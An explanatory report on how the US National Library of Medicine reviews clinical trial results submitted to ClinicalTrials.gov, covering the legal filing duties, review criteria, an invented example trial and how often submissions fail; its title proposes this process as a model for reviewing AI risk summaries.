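# Quality control review of trial results at ClinicalTrials.gov, and whether AI risk summaries could be reviewed the same way

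## What is the ClinicalTrials.gov results database, and who must file in it?

ClinicalTrials.gov is a public website where companies and researchers register clinical studies and, for many of them, later report the results. The National Library of Medicine (NLM), part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), runs it. NLM staff check each set of submitted results for errors, gaps and contradictions, and return it if they find serious ones. They do not judge whether the trial was well designed or whether the treatment works.

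Quality control review at ClinicalTrials.gov has long tested whether an official can check how findings are reported without judging the findings themselves. In this kind of check, called a form review, the official checks whether a document is complete, clear and consistent with itself. A regulator might review AI developers' published summaries of how they assessed their models' severe risks in the same way. Trial reporting is the older case and offers much more evidence.

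### The 2007 law and the Final Rule

The National Library of Medicine (NLM) opened ClinicalTrials.gov in February 2000, under a 1997 law, mainly so that people with serious illnesses could find trials to join. NLM's *Report on the ClinicalTrials.gov Modernization Effort* (2024) cites more than half a million study records and 113,000 visitors a day.

A second purpose grew out of cases in which the published literature gave a skewed picture of a drug. Some sponsors left unfavourable studies unpublished, as with trials of the antidepressant Paxil in children. Others, as with the epilepsy drug Neurontin, published outcomes that differed from those in the protocol, the plan written before a trial starts. *ClinicalTrials.gov and Related Projects* (Zarin, Williams and colleagues, 2013), an account by the NLM staff who built the database, lists both among the reasons for public registration. Before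 Congress acted, a leading group of medical journal editors made advance registration a condition of publication from 2005, and new registrations rose from about 30 a week to 250.

Registration shows that a trial exists and what its investigators set out to measure, but not what they found. Congress therefore required NLM, in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 (FDAAA), to build a database of summary results within one year. The few precedents included a public register that GlaxoSmithKline kept of its own results under a 2004 settlement with New York's attorney general, and a Maine reporting law that the state later repealed. NLM launched its database in September 2008, the first of its kind that any government had opened to the public. Tables of adverse events, meaning harms to participants whether or not the treatment caused them, were optional until September 2009,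 when they became compulsory.

The statute left much of the detail to regulation. In September 2016 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), NIH's parent department, published that detail in *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2016), generally known as the Final Rule. It took effect on 18 January 2017. Until then, the duty to file results had covered only trials of products approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the Final Rule extended it to trials of unapproved products.

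### Who must file, and by when

Each covered trial has exactly one responsible party, the person or organisation that must file. By default this is the sponsor. If the trial runs under an FDA permission to test a drug or device, the sponsor is the holder of that permission; otherwise it is whoever started and controls the trial. The sponsor may pass the duty to the principal investigator only if the investigator conducts the trial, controls its data, has the right to publish the results and can meet the filing requirements.

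The filing duty applies to what the law calls an applicable clinical trial. For drugs and biological products such as vaccines, that means a controlled clinical investigation beyond phase 1, the earliest stage of human testing. For devices, it means a prospective study that compares a device with a control and measures health outcomes, but not a small feasibility study. FDA-ordered surveillance of marketed devices in children also counts. "Controlled" has a wider meaning here than in ordinary scientific usage and covers any trial with at least one arm (a group of participants who receive a given treatment) and an outcome measure fixed in advance, even without a comparison group. The trial also needs a link to the United States. Zarin, Tse and colleagues (2011), in *The ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database*, define this link as at least one American site or FDA permission to test the product.

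Results are due one year after the primary completion date. This is the day investigators examined or treated the last participant to collect data for the primary outcome, whether the trial ended as planned or stopped early. If a trial has several primary outcomes, it is the day data collection is complete for all of them. The date can fall well before the study ends. For example, if a trial's primary outcome is blood pressure at six months but it follows participants for five years, it reaches primary completion when the last participant has the six-month reading.

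A responsible party can lawfully file results later in two ways. According to NIH's *Delayed Results* (2026), it can certify before the deadline that the product is not yet approved and development continues, or that the manufacturer has applied, or will apply within a year, for approval of a new use. It can also ask the NIH director for an extension for good cause. In *Submission for OMB Review; 30-Day Comment Request* (2026), a notice estimating the database's paperwork, NIH expects 5,150 certifications a year but only 175 extension requests and appeals. A trial with no results on the site a year after primary completion is therefore not necessarily late.

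### What a results record holds

NLM's *ClinicalTrials.gov Results Quality Control Review Criteria* (2018) divides the scientific content of a record into four modules. Participant flow gives the number of people in each group who started and finished each stage of the trial. Baseline characteristics describe those people at the start, including their age and sex. The outcome module reports every primary and secondary outcome for each group, with its unit and time frame, and any statistical analyses that compare the groups. The adverse events module lists all serious harms, plus other harms that affected more than 5% of any group. The record also includes a few administrative items, such as limitations and caveats, a contact for questions, and any agreement that restricts the investigator from discussing the results. Under the Final Rule, responsible parties also upload the full protocol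 and the statistical analysis plan.

Apart from the uploaded documents, the record consists almost entirely of tables. FDAAA required HHS to consider adding technical and lay narrative summaries, but in the Final Rule HHS declined to require either. Responsible parties cannot volunteer an interpretation, because submissions may not include subjective narratives (Dobbins, Cox and colleagues, 2017, *Characterizing Major Issues in ClinicalTrials.gov Results Submissions*). A record has no discussion section or conclusion. This partly explains how NLM can review results without taking a view on them, since its reviewers never have to decide whether to allow a sentence such as "the drug was safe and effective."

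### How the review began

NLM already checked registrations by hand before 2007, but its staff were not sure they could do the same for results. They had no independent copy of the trial data to compare with a submission, and Zarin and colleagues recall in the 2013 account that staff had thought it would be impossible to know whether an entry was correct. Once submissions came in, however, staff could see that some were plainly wrong or impossible to interpret. In their 2011 article, Zarin and colleagues give the example of a mean age of 624 years, which is clearly an error, but note that a reviewer cannot tell whether a mean age of 62.4 years is the true figure.

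The doubt cannot have lasted long, because a draft guide for people filing results, *Quality Assurance/Quality Control Review* (2009), already contains a three-page checklist. It is dated 9 January 2009, less than four months after the launch. Its general standards are apparent validity, meaningful entries, logic and internal consistency, and formatting. NLM was already applying much the same standards to registrations, so it appears to have extended an existing method to results.

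Under the draft guide, every submission received a general review, and records that passed it then received a detailed one. The detailed review covered spelling mistakes, unexplained abbreviations, and commas used as decimal points. Reviewers also compared numbers across the record. For instance, the number of people who started the trial had to match the enrolment figure, or the responsible party had to explain the difference.

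The 2013 account of the early process is slightly different, with two reviewers evaluating every initial submission and commenting on minor matters such as typing errors. The two reviewers may correspond to the two levels of review, but neither document specifies whether a different person handled each level. Both show that NLM's early review was far more exacting than it could sustain. As submissions increased, NLM assigned one reviewer to each record, who could ask for a second opinion on a complicated case. It also told reviewers to concentrate on major issues, by which Zarin and colleagues mean problems that affect whether a general reader of the medical literature can understand the data. NLM narrowed the scope because of workload, not because anyone had concluded that spelling and layout lay outside a form review.

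NLM first tried to train its senior registration reviewers to review results, but they lacked the background. It then hired part-time reviewers from an academic centre that specialises in evaluating medical evidence. They understood trial design well but struggled to master the filing system and its requirements. NLM settled on full-time, on-site staff with advanced training in epidemiology, biostatistics or a related field. Checking for form still required considerable scientific training, but it was general training. NLM did not look for specialists in particular diseases, and the same reviewers handled trials in cancer, heart disease and rheumatology.

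### Who enforces the duty to file

NLM only runs the site, reviews submissions and posts them publicly. Responsible parties file through a non-public website, the Protocol Registration and Results System (PRS), where records pass automated checks before a reviewer sees them. Since January 2020, NLM has been able to post results within 30 days of filing even if the review is unfinished (National Library of Medicine, 2020).

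Tidmarsh, writing as head of the FDA's drug centre in *FDA Focuses on Closing the Clinical Trial Reporting Gap for Research Integrity*, explains that NLM maintains the database and the FDA oversees compliance. The FDA can send a warning known as a Pre-Notice of Noncompliance, then a formal Notice of Noncompliance, and the law provides for civil fines. The law also allows federal agencies that fund trials to withhold grant money when results are missing. NIH, which is NLM's parent body, decides on extensions. It also funds trials, and its own policy requires results from some trials that the law does not cover.

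On 30 March 2026 the FDA sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 registered trials. On 13 April it announced that 29.6% of the trials that were past their deadline and very likely to fall under the law had no results on file (FDA, 2026). The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that the agency did not disclose which years it had examined or how the trials were split between drugs and devices, so the figure is hard to compare with other estimates.

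Some of the reminders went to people who had filed results but might not have completed NLM's review. An unfinished review can therefore draw the attention of an agency that can fine the responsible party, although NLM itself only returns the record with comments. Completing the review gives no legal clearance, and Zarin and colleagues warned in 2011 that a posted record might still fall short of the law. The Final Rule separately forbids submitting information that is "false or misleading in any particular", with civil or criminal penalties for violations. That duty rests on the responsible party, who has the trial data.

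### How many results NLM receives

The results database has grown much faster than the registry it is part of. The 2026 totals below come from MedDeviceGuide's *Medical Device Clinical Trials* (2026), which cites NLM's statistics page for them.

| Date | Registered studies | Studies with posted results | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2010 | 96,026 | 2,324 | Zarin and colleagues (2011) |
| March 2013 | 141,696 | over 8,320 | Zarin and colleagues (2013) |
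| July 2026 | 593,334 | 79,112 | MedDeviceGuide |

About 13% of registered studies now have posted results. This figure does not measure compliance, because the registry also includes observational studies, phase 1 trials, trials with no American connection and trials still under way, and the law does not require results for any of these.

In September 2010, NLM was receiving about 30 new and 80 revised results submissions a week, and its staff estimated that full compliance with FDAAA would bring more than 100 new ones a week. In 2012, staff reviewed 265 records with results each week and posted about 125. At the time of the 2013 account, the entire ClinicalTrials.gov team had 26 positions, 17 of them for review and programming combined.

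The estimates for 2026 in NIH's February notice add up to about 10,760 first-time results submissions a year, or 207 a week, plus about 410 updates a week. Of the first-time submissions, 7,400 come from regulated trials, 2,100 are voluntary, and 1,200 fall under NIH's own policy. The remaining 61 are cases in which a voluntary filing triggers further duties. NIH assumes that a typical first submission takes 40 hours of work. The true number of submissions is probably lower, because the notice uses 7,400 both for the regulated trials that register in a year and for those that file results, as though every one of them reported.

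## What happens to a results submission after it is filed?

Every results submission goes through automated checks in the PRS and then a manual review by NLM. It may pass between NLM and the responsible party more than once before the review ends.

### Entry, automated checks and release

The research team types its results into the PRS field by field or uploads them as a structured data file. Each outcome measure has separate fields for its title, description, time frame and unit, along with a table for the numbers. This structure makes automated checks possible, because a simple rule can detect an empty unit field but not a unit missing from a paragraph of prose.

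The PRS checks the record against its rules before submission and lists problems as errors or warnings. The team must clear every error before it can release the record. Someone then marks the record as complete, and the responsible party approves and releases it, as NLM explains in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Releasing the record files it with NLM, and some trials are missing from the public site only because nobody has released their finished records.

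The example of a trial that measures blood pressure at six months illustrates what each check can catch.

| Entry for the blood pressure outcome | Who or what catches the problem |
|---|---|
| The unit field is empty | The PRS, because the field is compulsory |
| The table has a unit but no mean for one group | The PRS, through a rule that looks for missing values |
| The unit is "kilograms" | The reviewer, who knows that kilograms do not measure blood pressure |
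| The mean is 124, but the trial's own data give 142 | Nobody, unless another part of the record contradicts it |

The automated rules accept kilograms because the field is filled in and the unit is real. The reviewer also misses the wrong mean, because NLM has no copy of the trial data to check it against.

### Major and advisory comments

Reviewers write major and advisory comments. A major comment identifies an apparent error, deficiency or inconsistency, and the responsible party must address it before the review can end. Advisory comments are optional suggestions for making the record clearer. By October 2019, NLM had revised its comments to separate the two kinds, and it described the procedure that month in a presentation, *Updated Quality Control and Posting Procedures* (2019).

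NLM illustrates a major comment with a record for an invented drug, Remuverol. One table gives the "performance status" (a score for how well a patient can manage everyday activities) of 29 participants at the start of the trial. Five participants scored 0, 23 scored 1 and one scored 2. Every cell is filled in and the counts add up to 29, but a reader cannot tell whether 0 is good or bad, or how high the scale goes.

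The reviewer first states, in a standard sentence, that information about the scale appears to be missing. In more detailed guidance, the reviewer then asks the responsible party either to describe each category or to name the scale, give its lowest and highest values, and specify which end is better. In the corrected table, the labels run from "fully active" at 0 to "completely disabled" at 4, a footnote describes the scale, and the two categories that no participant fell into are included. The original counts are unchanged. The reviewer made the table readable but did not judge the drug or whether performance status was worth measuring.

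The responsible party sees both parts of the comment in the PRS. If NLM posts the results before the review is over, the public sees only the standard sentence. After making changes, the responsible party releases the record again, and it goes back through the automated checks and the manual review. Each round is one review cycle, and the cycles continue until a review produces no major comments.

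### The 25-day deadline

Under section 11.64(b) of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the NIH director may electronically notify a responsible party of apparent errors, deficiencies or inconsistencies in a submission. The responsible party must "correct or address" all of them within 25 calendar days of the notice for results, or 15 for registrations. The same duty and deadline apply to anyone who voluntarily submits results for a trial that began on or after 18 January 2017 and studied an FDA-regulated product.

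In NLM's Remuverol example, the sponsor files on 18 January 2020 and gets the record back on 17 February. It files again 22 days later, on 10 March, which is within the 25-day limit.

The regulation does not distinguish major comments from advisory ones. As written, the duty covers every problem in the notice, but NLM's procedure makes some comments optional.

Section 11.64(b) has no separate provision for a responsible party who believes that the entry is right and the reviewer is wrong. The only room for disagreement is in the word "address", which the section does not define. The natural reading is that a responsible party can address a comment by explaining why the entry is correct, as NLM's 2009 draft guide already allowed for enrolment figures. This matters because an apparent inconsistency may reflect something unusual about the trial rather than a mistake. The section does not specify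 who decides whether an explanation is good enough, and it provides no appeal. In practice NLM decides, because the review continues until its staff have no major comments.

A responsible party who discovers an error that NLM has not noticed also has 25 days to correct or address it. This duty and the duty to update results at least once a year, if they change, both end once the responsible party has submitted all the required results and dealt with every problem in NLM's notices. Finishing the review is not a defence against enforcement.

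Responsible parties do not always resubmit a record that fails quality control. Boyd, Smith and colleagues (2018) examined 1,114 such records that NLM first received in the second half of 2017, and found that 925 of them, or 83%, were resubmitted. This figure is probably for registrations, since Boyd and colleagues cite the 15-day limit, and the rate for results may be different.

### Who the reviewers are, and what help they give

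The National Library of Medicine (NLM) has published more about whom it hires as reviewers than about how it trains them afterwards. According to its 2024 modernisation report, completed reviews can receive a quality score from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). A score of 1 means that the reviewer found every issue and commented on it appropriately. NLM aims for every review it checks to score 1 or 2.

Reviewers work from written criteria and a set of standard comments. The standard comments presumably save time and should make it more likely that two sponsors with the same problem receive the same request. In the 2019 presentation, NLM announced that it had reached its staffing goals and cleared its backlog of results, but did not give the number of reviewers.

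The comments are the main help NLM gives on a particular record. The detailed part of a comment explains what to add and links to a guide to common errors. Responsible parties can also email NLM with questions. Most of the other support is general. NLM launched step-by-step tutorials on submitting results in August 2019, and it has published figures on review cycles and the most common major issues so that sponsors can see where others go wrong. It also runs a practice version of the PRS, publishes short instructional videos and sends an email bulletin to more than 17,000 subscribers. In October 2023, NLM staff answered questions from an audience of 113 in an online session on the new PRS.

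### AI tools for checking and drafting

NLM has built two AI tools to help its reviewers with results. One uses an outcome measure's title and description to suggest one of 116 units, which the reviewer can compare with the unit in the record. This could catch an entry such as blood pressure in kilograms, which an ordinary validation rule would miss. The other tool predicts whether an outcome measure lacks information about its scale, the same kind of gap as in the Remuverol table. NLM does not specify whether either tool uses a language model. With both tools, the reviewer still decides whether to comment.

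There is little evidence that these tools help. NLM tested the unit tool by measuring how long four reviewers spent on records with major issues in three four-week periods: before the tool was introduced, after it was introduced, and after its interface was redesigned. Review times seemed to fall slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Quality scores stayed high, but NLM had scores for only 11 records across all three periods. It still concluded that the technology "generally reduced the time required" for review, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The first and last periods were also a year apart, so other changes could have affected the reviewers' speed.

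A tool for checking units could save reviewers only a limited amount of time, because mismatched units appeared in just 19% of the first submissions that had major issues between July 2020 and July 2021.

Researchers outside NLM have tried using language models at an earlier stage, to draft records. Baluguri and Anderson (2026), in *Retrieval-enhanced drafting of ClinicalTrials.gov data elements from clinical protocols*, tested a system called ChatCT at the University of California, Davis. ChatCT searches a trial's protocol for the ten passages most relevant to a given part of the registration. It then passes them to a version of GPT-4, with instructions on the format the PRS requires.

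Baluguri and Anderson compared ChatCT's drafts for 29 completed trials with the entries that people had written. The drafts were close in meaning to those entries, with an average similarity score of 0.82 out of 1. Such a score can be high even when a draft gets one important detail wrong, so it is weak evidence of accuracy. The drafts followed the required format less reliably. By the researchers' own checklist, 91% of the required fields for study design were acceptable, but only 57% of those for the study description. A draft could lose marks for writing "double-blind" in the masking field, where the PRS requires the set term "Double". Baluguri and Anderson concluded that the drafts still needed an automated format check before submission.

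GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models would probably do better. But ChatCT drafts only registrations, and the protocol contains most of the information they need. A results record also needs numbers from the trial's data, and if a drafting tool miscopied one, the record could still look correct to NLM.

### The new PRS

NLM began modernising ClinicalTrials.gov and the PRS in August 2019. It redesigned the review of registrations first. By September 2024, reviewers could receive assignments and carry out reviews in one dashboard. Responsible parties could see each comment beside the relevant part of the record and no longer had to open a separate document.

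Results took longer to move to the new system. In mid-2025, according to the National Library of Medicine, people could enter results there but had to return to the old system, now called the Classic PRS, to approve and release them. That September, NLM Technical Bulletin's *Advancing Modernized PRS Features* (2025) announced that all the results modules were available in the new system. The new system puts an icon in any table cell that contains an error, and users can hover over the icon to read what is wrong, so they can fix the simplest mistakes as they type.

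In May 2026 NLM declared the modernisation complete. By then the new PRS was the primary system for submitting registrations and results, according to the NLM Technical Bulletin's *Phasing Out the Classic PRS* (2026). A single dashboard now shows how many automated messages and reviewers' comments there are for each module of a record. NLM aims to phase out the results modules of the Classic PRS in 2027, once enough users have moved. NLM did not say whether its own results reviewers had switched to the new system, or what would happen to the two AI tools it had built into the old one.

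The modernisation has made problems easier to find but has not changed the legal duties. HHS amended the Code of Federal Regulations in December 2024 to update the web addresses in the Final Rule, but left the 25-day deadline unchanged.

### Staff cuts and the 2025 shutdown

A person must read every submission, so the review depends on NLM having enough staff. HHS made large staff cuts at NIH in 2025. Bloomberg Law's *RFK Jr. Hits NIH With More Layoffs, Plans to Bring Others Back* (2025) reported that the April round targeted 1,200 NIH employees and that about 200 more received layoff notices in early May. An official said HHS would bring a similar number back in critical areas. No public evidence shows whether NLM lost results reviewers in 2025 or 2026, or whether reviews became slower.

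The government shutdown in autumn 2025 had a more visible effect, at least on registrations. In October, Loma Linda University (2025) told its researchers that the PRS was accepting new registrations only for applicable clinical trials, and that they might be unable to release updates to other records. Citeline's *Clinical Trial Registration and the US Government Shutdown* reported that NLM was still processing a wider group of studies, including any funded by a US agency or conducted in a US state. Sponsors of other studies reported delays in posting. Citeline also noted that ClinicalTrials.gov had issued no comprehensive public guidance, which may explain why the two accounts differ.

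The University of British Columbia (UBC) advised its researchers to keep screenshots and error messages as proof that they had tried to register. On 4 December, UBC's *Clinical Trial Registration Following Resumption of U.S. Government Services* (2025) announced that the system was working again. The restrictions probably affected results less than registrations, because most results submissions come from applicable clinical trials, which NLM continued to process. None of these notices gives figures for how long results review took during the shutdown.

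## What do reviewers check, and what do they leave alone?

NLM's reviewers work from published criteria. The latest version for results appears to be the 15-page *ClinicalTrials.gov Results and Document Upload Quality Control Review Criteria* (2018). It has 113 numbered criteria for the four scientific modules, many repeated across modules, and seven more for uploaded documents. A companion document, *ClinicalTrials.gov Protocol Registration Quality Control Review Criteria*, covers the registration half of the record.

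The results criteria begin with a 13-point style guide, which includes writing in the third person and preferring "participants" to "subjects". NLM warns that reviewers might not comment on every formatting problem, because the review "focuses on substantive issues", meaning problems that affect whether a reader can understand the data. NLM does not judge whether a study's methods and evidence justify its conclusions, which is what a substantive review normally means.

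### What the criteria cover

Most of the criteria concern completeness, agreement between tables, intelligibility, plausibility or neutral wording.

A complete record must report all the data collected for every primary and secondary outcome that the investigators specified in advance, or explain why data are missing. For example, if the outcome is blood pressure at six months, the team cannot submit figures from a date when half the participants had reached only month three. The adverse event tables cover every serious event regardless of cause, so the reviewer does not have to decide whether the treatment caused a heart attack.

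Reviewers check that participant numbers agree across the record's tables. They compare the number who started with enrolment, and check that the number who start a second stage matches the number who completed the first. Nobody may appear for the first time in a baseline, outcome or adverse event table. In their 2011 article, Zarin and colleagues give an example of a record that breaks this rule, with two groups totalling 400 people in its first two modules but three groups totalling 600 in its outcome tables.

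The number of people enrolled in a trial can differ from the number who started it without either being wrong. CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, tells its researchers that people count as enrolled once they have given consent and agreed to take part, but as started only once the team has assigned them to a group. Someone who drops out in between is therefore counted as enrolled but not as started.

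Exceptions like this limit what software can do. Zarin and colleagues explained in 2013 that an automated rule can block a submission only if it holds for every possible record, because even one exception in a thousand would cause trouble. The PRS can therefore reject a record in which more people completed a stage than started it. For less certain problems, it can display a note that does not block the submission, but NLM has to limit these notes because people who see too many start to ignore them all. The remaining cases need a human reviewer.

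Much of the document is about intelligibility, which means that each measure has to make sense without the rest of the record. If a table counts "participants with response", the description must define a response. A time frame must describe what happened to each participant, so "from enrollment to end of treatment at 8 weeks" is acceptable but "until end of study" is not. Zarin and colleagues describe an outcome that fails this test. Its description mentions a clinical evaluation of adverse events, laboratory parameters and imaging, and its table lists 100 participants in one group and 96 in the other. A reader cannot tell what those people did or what happened to them.

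Reviewers look especially closely at scales, which were the problem in the Remuverol record. The 2009 draft guide already required each scale's range and direction. CU Anschutz's *Outcome Measures Using Scales/Scores* is a template with blanks for the scale's full name, what it measures, its lowest and highest scores, and whether higher scores mean a better or worse outcome.

The data must also have "face validity", meaning that they look plausible. Zarin and colleagues give two examples of data that fail this test: a mean of 263 hours of sleep a day, and a "time to disease progression" reported as 42 and 21 participants instead of in days or months. NLM does not allow placeholders such as 0 or 999 for missing data, because readers could mistake them for real values.

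Finally, outcome titles should be neutral where possible. NLM's example is "Change in Systolic Blood Pressure", not "Decrease in Systolic Blood Pressure". *ClinicalTrials.gov PRS Protocol Registration* (2026), a list of common errors from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), applies the same rule to registrations and corrects "Improvement in pain after treatment" to a mean change in pain score. Neutral titles keep a favourable claim out of a prominent part of the record. They also make the values clearer, since under "Decrease in Systolic Blood Pressure" a reader could not be sure whether −4 meant a fall or a rise.

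### The rule on written conclusions

Under the criteria for every module, written results or conclusions may not be "the only means of reporting data" in any free-text field.

Read literally, this rule allows a written result as long as the numbers are also in a table. Other NLM descriptions are stricter. According to NLM's *About the Results Database*, responsible parties submit results in tables "without discussions or conclusions". Dobbins and colleagues, who worked on the database, rule out subjective narratives altogether. It is unclear from the criteria whether a reviewer would ask a sponsor to delete a conclusion next to a complete table. Dobbins and colleagues found that written results or conclusions were among the most common major issues, so reviewers do enforce the rule in some form.

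Reviewers don't have to judge most claims because the rule makes sponsors report them as data. A sponsor that wants to say its drug relieves pain must enter the number of people analysed in each group, a summary figure for each group, a unit and usually a measure of how widely the values varied. The reviewer then only has to check whether the table is complete and readable.

For a statistical analysis, the sponsor can likewise report which groups it compared, which test it used and the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatments had the same effect. NLM requires the p-value that the sponsor calculated, not the threshold it chose in advance for calling a result significant. The form has a field for the p-value, which others can recalculate from the trial data, but none for a judgement that the treatment is effective.

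Sponsors can still use prose to describe an analysis that does not fit the standard statistical fields. They can also fill in a field for limitations and caveats, for which the 2018 document has no section of criteria. The uploaded protocol and statistical analysis plan may contain many pages of scientific argument. Reviewers check that these files are in English, have a correct cover page and date, and contain no tracked changes. They also check that the files do not identify any participant or black out information that the law requires. None of the criteria for uploaded documents concerns the quality of the argument.

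### An invented trial of 200 people

In this invented example, a company tests a drug called lumbrexin on 200 people with chronic back pain. Half take lumbrexin and half take ibuprofen, and everyone completes the 12-week trial. The company files a results record with four faults. The PRS might catch some automatically, but the example assumes that all four reach a reviewer. The reviewer's comments are also invented, except for the first sentence about the scale, which is the standard one from NLM's *Updated Quality Control and Posting Procedures*.

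| What the company enters | Comment from the reviewer | Corrected entry |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment is 200, but the baseline table has 104 people on lumbrexin and 100 on ibuprofen, a total of 204. | The number of baseline participants appears inconsistent with enrolment. Please correct it or explain the difference. | 100 people in each group, a total of 200. |
| "Use of extra painkillers": 130 percent of participants on lumbrexin and 145 percent on ibuprofen. | A percentage of participants cannot be higher than 100. Please check the data and the unit. | "Participants who took extra painkillers": 52 people on lumbrexin and 58 on ibuprofen. |
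| "Decrease in back pain": a mean of 3.1 points on lumbrexin and 1.9 on ibuprofen. | Information about the scale used in this measure appears to be missing. Please give its name and range, and specify which end is better. Please also use a neutral title. | "Change from baseline in back pain at 12 weeks": a mean of −3.1 on lumbrexin and −1.9 on ibuprofen, on a numerical rating scale from 0 (no pain) to 10 (worst pain). |
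| "Sleep": zero participants analysed. The description reads "Lumbrexin improved sleep more than ibuprofen." | Written results appear in place of data. Please report the data in the table. | "Hours of sleep per night at 12 weeks": a mean of 6.4 on lumbrexin (standard deviation 1.1) and 6.1 on ibuprofen (standard deviation 1.2), with 100 people analysed in each group. |

The reviewer can see that 204 and 200 conflict but can't tell which is right. The company checks its data and finds that it counted four people twice.

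The impossible percentages have a different cause. The company entered the number of times people took extra painkillers, not the number of people who took them. It could have kept 130 and 145 if it had changed the title and unit to match. CU Anschutz gives similar advice for a related comment, made when a sponsor has chosen the wrong type of summary figure, such as "number" for a mean. The researchers may need to check the study data to tell whether to correct the figures or the label.

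The missing scale matters because a fall of 3.1 points is large on a 10-point scale but small on a 100-point scale. The word "decrease" in the title is a lesser problem. NLM does not mark individual criteria as major or advisory, so a reviewer might treat it as either.

The original sentence in the sleep entry sounds like a clear success, but the table shows a difference of 0.3 hours, or 18 minutes, a night. A standard t-test, which compares two means, gives a p-value of about 0.07, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The company had to replace its claim with numbers that readers can judge for themselves, so the reviewer did not have to run this test or dispute the claim.

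The trial also has a serious flaw that the reviewers don't comment on. The ibuprofen group took only 200 milligrams once a day, far less than doctors usually prescribe for chronic back pain. This low dose favored Lumbrexin, so the difference in pain scores is weak evidence of how it compares with ibuprofen at a proper dose.

NLM's criteria require the description of each group to include details such as the dose and how often people took it. "Ibuprofen 200 mg by mouth once a day for 12 weeks" meets this requirement. If the company had left out the dose, the reviewer could have asked for it. A reviewer with training in epidemiology might well notice that the dose is too low, but no criterion allows them to object to it. The flaw stays in the record, although a doctor who reads the description can spot it.

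### The limits NLM states

According to NLM's 2018 criteria, the review "does not assess the appropriateness of the scientific design and analytic approach". The choice of comparator is part of the design, so reviewers would not assess the ibuprofen dose. They would also not object to a trial that was too short to detect long-term harms, provided that the record gave its length correctly.

NLM also cannot ensure that the information is "truthful and non-misleading" as the regulations require, because its staff have no trial data to check it against. NLM says on its page about the database that staff check whether submissions are clear and informative, but that the site "cannot ensure scientific accuracy".

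A company whose record passes review may still have broken the reporting law, for instance by filing a year late. NLM can ask for revisions even after it posts the results.

NLM planned to give the public a similar warning on records still under review. In its October 2019 presentation, it showed a sample notice that staff "do not verify the scientific validity or relevance of the submitted information". The word "relevance" extends the disclaimer to the choice of outcomes, so a reviewer would not object if the lumbrexin trial had measured only a chemical in the blood and never asked patients about their pain. In an early 2020 bulletin, NLM added that listing a study does not mean NIH endorses it.

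### Where checking form takes scientific judgement

This is a form review in the sense that reviewers never decide whether a treatment worked or whether a trial was well designed. But the work is more than clerical, because several criteria require scientific judgement, mostly about whether the record makes sense.

One difficulty is that fifteen of the criteria allow an exception if the responsible party gives a "valid" explanation or reason, but NLM does not define "valid". Suppose the lumbrexin company had planned to report a blood test but entered no data. A reviewer would probably accept the explanation that a freezer had failed and destroyed the samples. "We left out the results because they were not significant" would be unacceptable, since it would mean that the data exist. The reviewer needs to know how trials are run to tell these explanations apart, but does not need to know whether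 lumbrexin is effective. The reviewer also cannot check that the freezer failed, so "valid" can only mean that the explanation would account for the missing data if it were true.

Explanations for missing participants are harder to review. If 15 people stopped taking lumbrexin because of side effects and the company left them out of the pain analysis, the drug could look better than it is. The criteria require the number of participants analysed to match a stage in the participant flow, or the company to explain why it doesn't. The explanation "Participants who completed treatment" would satisfy this. NLM does not assess whether the exclusion biased the result, because that is a question about the analysis. Missing participants are common. In a sample of 700 results records, Zarin and colleagues found that 24% of trials reported results for 90% or less of their participants.

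The criteria for statistics come closest to a review of the science. The statistical method must be "consistent with the type of Outcome Measure data collected". For example, a t-test suits average pain scores but not counts of people in several unordered categories, such as reasons for taking extra painkillers. A reviewer who objects to the test is commenting on the analysis, even though NLM's disclaimer excludes the "analytic approach".

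The two positions are compatible if the criterion is narrow. A test that does not fit the type of data may mean that the company has mislabelled the test or the outcome, making the record inconsistent. The company still makes more debatable choices, such as whether to adjust for differences in pain at the start of the trial or how to allow for having tested many outcomes. But a company might have run an unsuitable test and described it accurately. A reviewer's comment would then point out a scientific mistake, which the company could not fix by rewording the record. In such cases, NLM's practice appears to go slightly further than its disclaimer suggests.

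To check whether a record covers all the pre-specified outcomes, a reviewer has to know what the investigators specified. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a primary outcome as the one of greatest importance in the protocol. Sponsors of newer trials have to upload the protocol, but none of the seven criteria for uploaded documents requires the reviewer to compare its outcomes with those in the results. The registration is easier to compare with the results. When Zarin and colleagues described the PRS in 2013, it copied the registered outcomes into the results form, where the sponsor could edit their titles, descriptions and time frames. A reviewer could therefore miss an outcome that was in the protocol but never in the registration.

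A vague registration makes the comparison even weaker. In August 2010, Zarin and colleagues examined the first primary outcome originally registered for each of 100 randomly chosen trials. In 36 trials, it named only a general area, such as anxiety. In another 25, it was more specific but still did not identify the figure the investigators would use, such as the change in score after eight weeks. If a sponsor registers only "anxiety" as the outcome, it can try several anxiety scales and report the most favourable one, and the results will still match the registration. Registrations may be more precise now, because UCSF treats a missing scale name or time point as an error. Outsiders can also look for changes, because the public site keeps earlier versions of each record.

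It is not obvious where judgements of plausibility should stop. Anyone can see that a day does not have 263 hours. Questioning an average blood pressure that no living person could have takes some medical knowledge, and doubting a trial in which every patient with an incurable cancer recovered takes considerably more. A reviewer who doubted that trial would be close to disbelieving the finding itself. Zarin and colleagues describe the test as whether data are plausible "on the basis of information provided", and their examples are contradictions or impossibilities. This suggests that a surprising result should pass if the record is consistent, although a sensible reviewer might still ask the sponsor to check the figure.

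Because reviewers have to use judgement, two of them could treat the same record differently. NLM's safeguards in 2013 included written procedures and weekly meetings about difficult cases. NLM also assigned resubmitted records to reviewers at random, so that they would see one another's comments. Each month, two senior staff members checked a random sample of every reviewer's work, and senior federal staff decided major questions of policy. It is hard to tell how well these safeguards worked. Dobbins and colleagues had a second reviewer look at 215 submissions from 2015, but the two reviewers worked in sequence, so the exercise could not show how often they would have raised the same issues independently.

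## How often do submissions fail review, and why?

Most results submissions fail their first review. Between 19 July and 15 August 2015, NLM reviewers found major issues in 240 of 358 first-time submissions (67%), according to Dobbins and colleagues. The first-round success rate, the share of submissions that drew no major comment, was 33%.

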